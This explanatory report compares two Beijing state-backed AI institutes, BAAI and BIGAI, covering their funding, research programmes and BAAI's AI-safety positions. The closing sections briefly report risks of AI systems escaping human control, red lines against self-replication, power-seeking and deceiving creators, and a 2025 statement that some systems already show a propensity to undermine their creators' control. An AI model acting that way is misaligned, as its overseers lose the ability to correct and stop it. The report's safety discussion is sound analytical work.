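# Beijing's two state-backed AI institutes compared: BAAI and BIGAI

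## What are BAAI and BIGAI, and who pays for them?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) are non-profit research institutes in Haidian, the Beijing district where Peking University and Tsinghua University are located. The city government and China's Ministry of Science and Technology back both institutes, which aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. BAAI opened in November 2018 and became known for very large neural networks, especially WuDao. BIGAI followed in late 2020 with a different approach, which its director calls "small data, big task", in which a machine should learn many tasks from few examples.

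The English names are easy to mix up, but the Chinese names are much easier to tell apart. BAAI is 北京智源人工智能研究院, or Zhiyuan for short (智源, roughly "source of intelligence"). BIGAI is 北京通用人工智能研究院. Its second word, *tongyong* (通用), means "general", and the institute uses the syllable Tong in the names of nearly everything it makes.

### BAAI

Beijing's science and technology commission and the Haidian government set up BAAI, with the science ministry's support, to carry out a municipal AI plan, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). The city never released a major document setting out this "Zhiyuan Plan", but its science commissioner described four jobs: building an open-source AI ecosystem, starting a joint laboratory that would also study basic ethical questions, recruiting talent, and making Beijing a world hub for AI. China's science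 minister, Wang Zhigang, and Beijing's mayor, Chen Jining, attended the institute's unveiling on 14 November 2018, according to Peking University's report *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018). Huang ran the university's computer science department.

Companies were involved in BAAI from the start. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) lists Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi as backers, along with Peking University, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The government was to supply funding and data. It is unclear how much money, if any, the companies contributed.

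In its early years BAAI looked as much like a grant-giver as a laboratory. It announced that it would support 100 AI scientists a year until 2021, at more than 500,000 yuan (about $74,800) each per year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). By January 2020 it had taken on 65, only four of whom worked in the private sector. Huang said they could pursue any project except those on an unpublished list. DigiChina described the strategy as providing space and money and leaving the rest to the experts. BAAI's own staff was still small in 2023, at about 100 people.

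BAAI describes its task as sending scientists into "no man's land" to make disruptive breakthroughs in AI theories, methods, tools and systems. Two weeks before BAAI's unveiling, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that scientists should venture into AI's 无人区 (literally "no man's land") and make disruptive breakthroughs in nearly the same list of areas. The city must have planned the institute well before then, so his speech cannot be the reason it was founded, but BAAI came to justify itself in his terms.

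*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes, lists Zhang Hongjiang as chairman, Huang as still dean, and Lin Yonghua as vice-president and chief engineer as of late 2024. That list may be out of date. A photograph in *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025), a Wire China article about the American decision to blacklist BAAI, shows Wang Zhongyuan representing the institute at its June 2024 conference, in a discussion with the chief executives of four Chinese AI companies.

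### BIGAI

BIGAI grew up around Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist with a Harvard doctorate. He spent 28 years in the United States, most recently at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and moved back full-time in September 2020 to found the institute. He still directs it, with Dong Le as executive vice-director. In BIGAI's 2026 brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general AI"), Zhu thanks the city, the science ministry and the Ministry of Education for their support.

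The education ministry is among BIGAI's backers but not BAAI's founders, which fits BIGAI's second role as a school. Zhu is also dean of Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and Technology, heads the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and holds a chair at Tsinghua. In 2021 he set up undergraduate classes in general AI at both universities. Since 2023 BIGAI has trained doctoral students jointly with universities across the country. It shares a national laboratory with Peking University and a municipal robotics laboratory with Tsinghua's automation department. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls BIGAI operationally "amalgamated" with the two universities' AI centres. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* also reports that BIGAI has about 30 leading scientists with degrees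 from American and British universities, and premises with room for 1,000 staff, though the number who work there may differ.

BIGAI describes a three-part division of labour. Professors and their students do original research inside the universities. An institute outside the universities, such as BIGAI, combines the results into whole systems and platforms, which no single professor's group is set up to do. Joint laboratories with companies then put the systems into use.

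In January 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) and the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked UCLA, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department for records of Zhu's research grants. They were following up a Newsweek investigation, which had counted at least $30 million in federal grants to projects that Zhu led, including $1.2 million from the Office of Naval Research in 2021, the year after he left. McKenzie (2024) reports in *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* that the science foundation told Newsweek it had learned of the risks in Zhu's foreign affiliations only near the end of the funding. The Defense Department replied that the grants involved many researchers and that international collaboration has benefits. When they announced the inquiry, the lawmakers did not allege that any of this money reached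 BIGAI. In CSET's account, Zhu's work at UCLA shaped his views on how to build AGI, and several of BIGAI's senior scientists trained under US government programmes.

### The money

Both institutes are what Chinese officials call "new-type R&D institutions" (新型研发机构). This type is meant to be better at turning discoveries into products than older state laboratories, which had trouble doing so. According to the translators' summary of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*, such institutions are not state-run, have income besides government funding, and let researchers profit from their inventions. Beijing had ten of them by May 2026, with a promise of long-term and stable support, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model*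 (2026).

The description "not state-run" is only loosely accurate. Deng placed BAAI under the "direction and support" of the city and district governments, and BIGAI says the city's Party committee and government guided its creation.

The only funding total found for either institute comes from VentureBeat, which reported in 2021, without giving a source, that the Beijing government had put 340 million yuan ($53.3 million) into BAAI in 2018 and 2019 alone. The figure is plausible given BAAI's known spending, since 65 scholars at 500,000 yuan each would cost about 33 million yuan a year. A city official promised in 2019 that the support would continue, but no later total for BAAI has been found. No budget for BIGAI has been found either, though figures for both may be in municipal accounts, so any claim about which institute gets more public money is a guess.

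BIGAI does publish how much money companies connected to it have raised. The brochure lists 暗物智能, which sells AI computing services and has raised more than 1 billion yuan, and 德塔智能, which makes control software for humanoid robots and has raised more than 100 million. A chip company has raised nearly as much as 德塔智能. Investors put this money into separate firms, and the institute may never receive any of it. Still, the fundraising fits the ministry's hope that such institutes would reach the market.

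### Why the same funders wanted a second institute

The funders do not seem to have explained publicly why they wanted BIGAI when they already had BAAI. But BAAI was already one in a series of institutes, following ones for biology, brain research and quantum information, and the city kept adding to the series. In its 2023 draft *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, the Beijing Municipal Government committed to organizing universities, new-type institutes and leading companies as parts of one system, and two AI institutes would not be unusual in such a plan.

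The state seems to have been hedging, though this is an inference. BAAI would pursue large models, and BIGAI would pursue the alternative in case large models failed. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes something similar at the national level, with large models taking a significant share of investment while leading state-funded institutes try other routes. In an interview with Yuan (*Song-Chun Zhu*, 2025), Zhu argued that China should explore several paths at once and not simply follow the American focus on data and computing power.

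The dates fit this reading poorly, however. BAAI released the first WuDao in March 2021, some months after BIGAI's founding. In early 2020 BAAI's declared research themes were still broad, covering the mathematical foundations of AI, machine learning, chips and system structures, and information search. The city can hardly have founded BIGAI to balance WuDao. It seems more likely that a well-known scientist was willing to come home with his own research programme, and the city, which was already building institutes to attract such people, built another. The funders may have come to value the hedge afterwards.

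### "Two bombs, one satellite"

Zhu has been much more open about why the state should pay. In March 2023 he submitted a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body he belongs to, which meets every spring alongside the national legislature. He urged China to raise AGI to the level of "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programmes that produced the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. He called AGI's influence equivalent to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*. He wanted the national government to plan clusters of AGI research, industry and investment funds under domestic control.

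CSET cites the comparison as a reason for American and allied governments to watch BIGAI closely. It is weaker evidence of the state's intentions than it sounds, because the speaker ran the institute that stood to gain most and other delegates at the same session made similar pitches. The president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek wanted a public computing platform for large models, and the founder of the security firm 360 wanted a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI". The proposal also came more than two years after BIGAI's founding, so it cannot explain why the institute was founded.

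The American lawmakers wrote that Zhu had called the AI race equal "in military importance" to the race for the atomic bomb. This overstates the comparison in ChinaTalk's translation, where the bomb is a metaphor for importance within information technology. Zhu did, however, put the military first among the fields that AGI would disrupt.

### What 通用人工智能 means, and what the state wants

Whether the state shares Zhu's goal depends partly on what it means by 通用人工智能. 人工智能 is "artificial intelligence", but 通用 can mean either "general" or "for general use". The full term may therefore refer to AGI, a machine with the range of a human mind, or only to general-purpose AI, which China already has in abundance, such as language models that both draft letters and write code.

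BIGAI clearly uses 通用人工智能 to mean AGI. It states in the brochure that the international academic name for its field is Artificial General Intelligence, and its logo arranges the letters A, G and I inside the character 通. Elsewhere, the English term depends on the translator. CSET's translators used "general purpose" AI for Zhu's term in the Yuan interview, although few people in China mean AGI more clearly than he does. The English version of the Beijing Municipal Government's (2023) measures on 通用人工智能 refers to promoting the "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) sector", and the first measures concern the supply of computing power.

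The ambiguity matters most for a claim by Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI is now a top-priority project of the national leadership, and that it went from an unspoken aim in 2017 to an explicit one by 2025. He traces this change through the 2017 national AI plan, Xi's Politburo sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025, the founding of BIGAI, the 2023 Beijing measures, competitions and plans in other provinces, and the August 2025 national "AI+" policy, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy.

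The documents Johnson cites usually still make sense if 通用人工智能 is read as "general-purpose AI" instead of "AGI". The 2017 plan has a line on "data-driven" 通用人工智能 and its mathematical theory, which would describe research on broadly capable models equally well. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for *applications* of 通用人工智能, which only makes sense if the technology already exists. In June 2025 the industry ministry distinguished general large models (通用大模型) from industry-specific ones, plainly using 通用 in its everyday sense. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018 and that early national policy stopped short of it. Much of his argument depends on calling the 2025 session a "tacit" endorsement and saying that the "AI+" policy "effectively" made applied AGI a benchmark.

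In a few places, 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) does not seem to mean large models. In the 2023 measures, the city also promised to explore "new paths" to it through robots and brain-inspired systems, which would be odd if the term covered the large models that the same measures already subsidise. The term cannot mean large models in BIGAI's name either.

Johnson answers the general objection by arguing that the leadership treats frontier research and everyday deployment as two halves of one strategy, so a document full of applications is no evidence against an interest in AGI. This is a fair answer to those who think China cares only about applications, but it also means that almost any AI policy would count in favour of his thesis. For example, the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), from the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform,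 lists applications in education, healthcare, the power grid, Party propaganda and censorship, and a government with no interest in human-level machines could have written the same list.

Johnson's best evidence is that the city of Beijing and the two national ministries that support BIGAI are paying for at least one serious attempt at AGI in the strict sense. The national leadership may have put AGI at the centre of its strategy, but the texts he cites do not establish this.

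## How has each institute tried to build general AI, and what has it produced?

### WuDao

In 2020 BAAI gathered more than a hundred researchers to build large models, in a project they named WuDao (悟道, roughly "awakening to the Way"). Such models are neural networks with billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and they learn from very large amounts of text, images or other data. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. BAAI and Tsinghua's first response, a Chinese-language model that December, had 2.6 billion. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist and BAAI's vice-director for academics, led the project, with colleagues from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

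WuDao 1.0, which BAAI unveiled in March 2021, had four branches, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*. Wen Yuan handled Chinese text. Wen Lan, trained on 650 million image-text pairs, matched pictures with sentences. Wen Hui wrote poems and made captioned images, and Wen Su predicted the structures of very long proteins.

WuDao 2.0 followed within three months and made BAAI famous. Feng reported in *US-China tech war* that the model had 1.75 trillion parameters and was trained on 4.9 terabytes of images and text, including 1.2 terabytes each of Chinese and English text. It had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 and more than Google's Switch Transformer, which had held the record since January with 1.6 trillion.

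The reported results were also good. CogView, which draws pictures from captions, outscored OpenAI's DALL·E on a standard image benchmark. GLM, a text model, beat earlier systems such as Google's BERT and T5 on a wide range of language tasks. BAAI also reported near-human poetry in tests where judges had to tell the machine's poems from a person's.

However, these results reveal little about a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China’s Large Language Model Landscape*, found that WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models, although the press had described it as a single system that could do everything from writing to protein folding. GLM had 11.3 billion parameters and CogView had 4 billion. The largest WuDao language model on their list had 198 billion, about a ninth of the advertised figure. They knew of no paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter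 model, which made it hard for outsiders to assess.

### Why the parameter count misled

WuDao's biggest model was a mixture of experts, a network divided into many sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which process each piece of input. Its 1.75 trillion parameters would therefore not be comparable with GPT-3's 175 billion, even if the figure were fully documented. To train such networks, Tang's team wrote FastMoE, software that ran 47 times faster than a simple implementation.

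Suppose a network has 100 experts with 17.5 billion parameters each, or 1.75 trillion in all. For each word, a small routing network picks the two experts that seem best suited to it, so only 35 billion parameters are used. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters on every word, so the larger network does about a fifth as much arithmetic per word despite having ten times as many parameters. (These are round numbers for illustration, and WuDao's actual design may have differed.) The idle experts still have some value, because they process other words and let the network store more. But adding experts raises the parameter count with little extra computation per word.

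In October 2021, Alibaba trained a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters. By Ding and Xiao's figures, this took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

The race to build larger models continued for some months before interest in size alone faded. In April 2022 BAAI, Tsinghua, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab presented BaGuaLu, a 14.5-trillion-parameter model trained on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer, and reported that the same system could train one with 174 trillion. At about the same time DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Chinchilla, which showed that adding training data may help as much as adding parameters. By that standard, many of the largest models had been trained on far too little data. Huawei, for instance, had stopped training its 200-billion-parameter model after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or one token for every five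 parameters.

BAAI's next notable language model, GLM-130B, was much smaller, with 130 billion parameters. BAAI released it with Tsinghua and the company Zhipu in August 2022. Its makers used about eight times as much computing to train it as Alibaba had used for its 10-trillion-parameter model. GLM-130B was open-source and fitted on a single server, but users had to apply for access, stating their backgrounds and intended uses. In the same year BAAI released an Arabic language model and a multilingual image generator, and helped Tsinghua build CogVideo, an open-source model that makes videos from text.

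Organizing so many researchers also led to embarrassment for BAAI. In April 2022, critics found more than ten plagiarized sections in its review of large models, a 200-page paper with nearly a hundred co-authors.

WuDao's main legacy may be the companies that its people built. Tang and his team founded Zhipu to develop uses for WuDao. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, and Liu Zhiyuan co-founded ModelBest. At BAAI's June 2026 conference, Huang Tiejun, now the institute's chairman, named all three as members of the original hundred, according to *对话智源王仲远*, Dong Yuqing's 2026 interview with BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan. Once companies could build their own language models, BAAI had less reason to compete with them.

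### From the next word to the next state

BAAI turned instead to models that handle several kinds of data at once. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. *Emu3* (2024) applies the same method to pictures and video. An encoder turns each image into a series of tokens from a fixed list. The model learns to predict the next token, whether it represents text or part of an image, and a decoder turns the predicted image tokens back into a picture. A video becomes a longer series of tokens, so the model can continue a clip by predicting the tokens that follow.

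Most image and video generators of the time, including OpenAI's Sora, used diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. BAAI's researchers reported that Emu3 could compete with diffusion models on VBench, a test of video generation, using only next-token prediction. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, and according to Dong, it was the second Chinese paper on large models to appear there, after one by DeepSeek.

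The successor, Emu3.5, learned from more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos (Emu3.5 Team, 2025). Producing an image one code at a time is slow, so the team added a step that lets the model fill in many codes in parallel. BAAI calls Emu3.5 a world model, meaning one that predicts how a scene or environment will change, including in response to actions.

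By 2026 Wang wanted a stricter meaning. "The competition is no longer about how large the parameters are," he said that January, as zhangxinyue (2026) reports in *China's BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding*. The aim was now to predict the next state of the world. Wang told Dong that generating video is not the same thing, because a video model will readily show pigs flying across the sky, and a robot that used such a model as its brain might think it could fly too. The Emu models had also left out actions, which a robot needs.

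BAAI launched Physis-v0.1, its first attempt at the stricter kind, on 12 June 2026. *从“预测下一个词”到“预测下一个物理状态”* (Guo Bohao, 2026) describes an encoder that converts video, depth measurements, three-dimensional scans, and force and touch signals into one compressed description of the physical state. The model predicts how this description will change rather than predicting each pixel. In one demonstration, the camera turned away from a clock and back, and the clock had moved on by the right amount. BAAI says the model covers more than fifty complex physical scenarios.

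BAAI calls Physis the world's first general world foundation model, but neither Guo nor CGTN (2026), China's English-language state broadcaster, reported any test scores from the launch. Wang considered the model "very early" and compared the field to deep learning in 2012. He thought gathering enough data might take another three to five years, and acknowledged that the whole approach might fail.

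Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026) credits Physis to Inverse Matrix, a start-up that was only four months old when it launched the model at BAAI's conference. One of the company's founders, Chen Boyuan, also heads a BAAI centre for world models, so Physis is probably a joint product, but it is unclear how much of the work BAAI did.

### The crow and the parrot

Zhu came to focus on the physical world by a different route. In 2004 he co-founded an institute in his home town to build large collections of labelled images. According to Thao and Ngo (2025) in *‘I have to do it’*, he had closed it by 2010, convinced that data and machine learning alone would not produce intelligence. In 2012 a neural network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, won a competition and set off the deep learning boom. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," Zhu wrote to his former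 doctoral adviser.

Zhu usually explains the difference by comparing large language models to parrots, which can repeat many words. He wants to build AI that is more like a crow, which can reach its own goals in the real world.

The "small data, big task" research programme is based on the same idea. Zhu describes today's language models as the opposite, "big data, small task", because they take in enormous amounts of data to do something narrow, such as predicting text. In his January 2025 interview with Yuan, he said general AI must be able to do an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself, and act from its own values. He explained the second requirement with a Chinese phrase for someone who sees what needs doing around the house.

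Zhu therefore thinks an AI must act in a world, because nobody can tell from text alone what needs doing. His 2025 book compares a language model to a brain in a vat, which can talk but whose words have no real connection to things.

The approach is still expensive. According to Thao and Ngo, people close to Zhu told *The Guardian* that he had received several hundred million dollars in research funding within five years of his return.

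### Tong Tong

BIGAI's attempt at general AI is Tong Tong (通通), a simulated girl. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) describes Tong Tong's design as having three parts, which Zhu labels C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, which organizes information and makes decisions. U covers abilities such as perceiving, speaking and moving. V is a set of value functions, which score states of the world by how desirable they are to the agent.

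In principle they work together as follows:

1. Tong Tong perceives its simulated surroundings, for example a room with a baby crying on the floor.
2. It interprets the scene, including what other people may want or feel.
3. Its values make some possible outcomes preferable to the present one, and this gives it a task that nobody has assigned.
4. It plans a series of actions and carries them out with its simulated body.
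5. It observes what happened and adjusts.

A chatbot, by contrast, usually waits for a user's request. BIGAI wrote its own operating system, TongOS, and programming language, TongPL, for agents that can act without one. None of these accounts explains how much of Tong Tong's behaviour is learned and how much BIGAI's engineers write by hand. This matters a lot because BIGAI promises AI that learns from small data.

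BIGAI has expanded Tong Tong's world in stages, Zhu told the state broadcaster CGTN in March 2026 (transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*). It began as a little room with a tabletop of toys, where Tong Tong learned to pick up, move and stack objects. A larger room let it walk, dance and turn somersaults. BIGAI then built a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine and simulated parents and grandparents, and later gave Tong Tong a younger brother, Tian Tian. It went on to add a kindergarten and finally a town. In one demonstration there, Tong Tong had to find out who was responsible for an apparently stray cat by going back and forth between different kinds of people.

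If the demonstrations are representative, Tong Tong can link several steps of perception, conversation and movement to pursue an open-ended goal. The demonstrations do not show how often it fails or how well it would perform in a place BIGAI did not design. Zhu calls Tong Tong the first AGI agent, but BIGAI puts only some of its abilities at the level of a five- or six-year-old, so it does not qualify if AGI means matching people at most cognitive tasks.

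That rating comes from the team's own scoring, as 晓静 (2026) notes in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, a report and interview for Tencent Technology. 晓静 also mentions coverage in *Science*, but the 2025 *Science* article discloses support from BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute, so it is not an independent check. Neither article cites an outside test of Tong Tong.

BIGAI has, however, released the code of a simulator, *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), with 115 indoor scenes, a continuous outdoor city and thousands of objects, on which agents can perform 28 kinds of interaction. In one test, an agent had to search several cluttered rooms and collect all the paper balls on the floor. People always succeeded, while an agent trained by a standard trial-and-error method succeeded 60% of the time. It often bumped into furniture or failed to get from one room to another. This agent was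 not Tong Tong, so its score is not evidence against Zhu's approach. But because the test is public and has a human baseline, a published score for Tong Tong would be better evidence of its abilities than another demonstration.

### Can large language models reach AGI?

Zhu has argued since the release of ChatGPT that large language models will not lead to AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes him comparing their development to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. He argues, among other things, that the models "lack causal and mathematical reasoning capabilities" and have no cognitive architecture.

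The point about mathematics is now wrong. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, on 8 September 2026, and about 10,000 of its AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. Even on Buckmaster's account, the agents had to turn a method into a complete proof.

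This also weakens a more general argument of Zhu's. In July 2026 he told 晓静 that scaling up data, parameters and computing is like giving a student piles of old exam papers, which will not give the student general ability. But the agents' training data contained no solution to Navier–Stokes, so they did much more than repeat what they had read.

As worded in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Zhu's claim is only that expanding the parameters of existing models cannot achieve AGI. That could still be true, because OpenAI did much more than expand parameters when it had thousands of agents working together. But this narrower claim is less interesting, because it doesn't describe what the leading laboratories now do.

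The proof provides little evidence about physical and social skill, where Zhu's argument was always stronger. A mathematical problem is fully stated at the start, and a computer can check the answer. Neither is true of tidying an unfamiliar kitchen or noticing that a guest is offended. People also chose the problem, so the proof does not show agents finding their own tasks in Zhu's sense.

Zhu does not appear to have replied publicly to the proof. In his latest statement on the question, the July interview seven weeks before the proof, he accepted that language models had improved at writing, conversation and using tools, and could be useful in industry. But he argued that it was a mistake to treat gains in particular abilities as a sign that AGI was near. He could say the same about Navier–Stokes. But if every new success counts as one more particular ability, it is hard to see what a language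 model could do to prove him wrong. His definition of AGI adds to the difficulty because it requires a machine to act from its own values. A system could outperform people at nearly all intellectual work without meeting that requirement, and most people would consider its performance more important.

### Where the two programmes meet

BAAI's leaders largely agree with Zhu on the importance of the physical world. Tang argued that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world", and Huang listed embodied AI and imitating the brain, alongside large models, as paths to AGI, as Hannas and colleagues record. Wang thinks language models can do almost nothing in physical settings. Along with Physis, BAAI launched RoboBrain Orca, a model meant to let robots work for long periods in warehouses and hotels. In March 2026, BIGAI presented 通脑 ("Tong brain"), a system to connect its simulated agents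 to robots.

Wang and Zhu still disagree about what is missing. Wang mostly wants more data, this time from robots and sensors, and expects it to do for world models what the internet did for language models. Zhu thinks more data will not help without the right architecture and values. He counts "world models" among the fashionable labels that investors chase, although he also criticizes language models for lacking a stable model of the world.

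BIGAI does use large models. In TongSIM, fixed rules and large language models together control the background characters, and vision-language models make the higher-level decisions for people in crowds. Zhu co-wrote the paper, though a single paper cannot show how common this is at BIGAI. Using a language model as a tool is consistent with his view that it is not AGI. But this use is awkward for his claim that such models have no social intelligence, because an agent that learns to deal with people in TongSIM learns partly from those models.

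## What has BAAI said and done about AI safety?

BAAI took a public position on AI risk six months after it opened, before it had trained any large model. It has since become better known for bringing people together to discuss the subject than for its own safety research.

### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. He headed BAAI's research centre on AI ethics. Huang Tiejun ran the institute, although China Daily called Zeng its director. Peking University, Tsinghua, two institutes of the Academy and an industry alliance endorsed the text the same day. Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* also lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers.

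Seven of the fifteen short principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. Many of them, such as fairness, privacy and informed consent, were standard by then. Google had published its own principles a year earlier, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had published its own that week.

Two of the principles directly concern advanced AI. "Control Risks" calls on developers to keep improving the reliability and "controllability" of their systems. "Long-term Planning" encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). This was early for China, where elite scientists first became concerned about frontier AI around 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank.

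The principles do not bind their signatories. The drafters presented them as an "initiative", used "should" in nearly every one, and named nobody to check compliance. They also left "controllability" undefined, so a developer could not use the principles to decide whether a particular model was safe to release. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles* (2019) judged the principles a step in the right direction but not enough.

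The principles can also conflict. "Open and Share" encourages open AI platforms to prevent monopolies. But a developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back and so gives up much of the control that "Control Risks" calls for. The principles include no rule for choosing between the two.

### The 2021 paper on AGI

Huang went into more detail two years later in a paper with six co-authors, including Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who also directed a major AI laboratory. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for security risks of AGI"; Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues, 2021) used the term 强人工智能, "strong AI", which avoids the ambiguity of 通用人工智能. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper as part of a project advising on AI strategy, so it was not a BAAI programme.

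The paper traces the danger to three sources:

- **Models that nobody can interpret.** If engineers cannot tell why a system acts as it does, they cannot predict what it will do in a new situation.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A system may fail even if its makers gave it the right goal.
- **"Autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control.** A system may come to act on purposes of its own.

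Liu and colleagues proposed assessing a system by its abilities, motivations and behaviour. During research, they recommended, scientists should verify the underlying theory, make models interpretable, set strict limits on the system's basic values and agree on technical standards. Once AGI is in use, they wrote, people should guard against human error and misuse, select the system's motivations and give it human values. They also called for international cooperation and for training more specialists.

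Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 newsletter article, notes that the three sources roughly match categories that Western safety researchers already used. But it finds the paper confused, above all about "consciousness". In one place the paper calls for AGI to develop a human-like consciousness through meta-learning (learning how to learn), where the word seems to mean whatever lets people learn quickly from few examples. Elsewhere the word means the quality that leads a machine to escape human control, so the paper, read literally, recommends building what it warns about.

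This is partly a problem of vocabulary. If "autonomous consciousness" means having goals of one's own and knowing one's situation, the third risk makes sense whether or not machines can feel. The section on values is harder to defend. The paper first calls evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidates and keep the best, a "feasible route" to giving AGI human values. It then says that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult, and that only copying a whole brain would do it. The paper proposes limiting a system's values as one of its main remedies but gives no workable way to do it.

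### Huang's spear and shield

Huang has long been both hopeful and worried about machines that surpass people. In 2015 he wrote that a "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than humanity, but that it was not yet clear whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2023 he signed an open letter from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

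By mid-2025 Huang was making a different argument. When an interviewer asked whether it was contradictory to push for both capability and safety, he replied that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. His answer played on the Chinese word for "contradiction", which is literally "spear-shield". He did not withdraw his support for the pause, and he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5. Logogram calls that claim implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

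The shield argument is strongest when the danger comes from other people. If criminals use AI to find security flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital can use AI to find and fix them first. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop a system, because the shield would have to hold against something more capable than the people who built it. Huang has consistently forecast AGI for around 2045, which may make it easier for him to believe the shields will be ready in time.

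In September 2026, Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, told Yicai Global that more effort should go into testing the reliability and security of models "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities" (*Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*). He spoke as an investor, not for BAAI. Huang has also said that spending on risks should match the passion for development, though he doubted it would.

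### BAAI as a host

BAAI has had more influence through its meetings. It has held a yearly conference since 2019, and the June 2023 conference included a full day on AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend or value. OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared by video and asked Chinese researchers to help with alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers, gave the closing talk. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, lectured on the risks of AI agents at the 2025 conference.

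Liu Sitong (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, reports that the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie spoke about AI and security at the opening of the June 2026 conference, then told Li Chaozhuo, a security researcher at BAAI, that people and AI would come to understand each other better. Liu names agents, world models, embodied intelligence and "AI self-evolution" among the topics of the 25 seminars. The others may have included a safety forum.

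In March 2024 BAAI co-hosted the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of mainly Chinese and Western scientists that issue joint statements. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records that the participants agreed on "red lines" against developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives.

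Huang signed the red lines, but they fit awkwardly with his later argument because they would forbid developing several AI abilities. He could reply that banning a few abilities is different from slowing AI as a whole. But one of those abilities is self-improvement, and banning it could slow progress a great deal.

The red lines, like the Beijing Principles, were not binding, and later IDAIS statements suggest that developers have already crossed some of them or come close. In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. In London in April 2026, they wrote that AI-enabled cyberattacks "are already upon us".

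BAAI's own part in the dialogues has shrunk since 2024, according to the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*:

| Meeting | Main subject | Signatories from BAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Joint research and funding for safety | Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan |
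| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a "global public good" | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | None |
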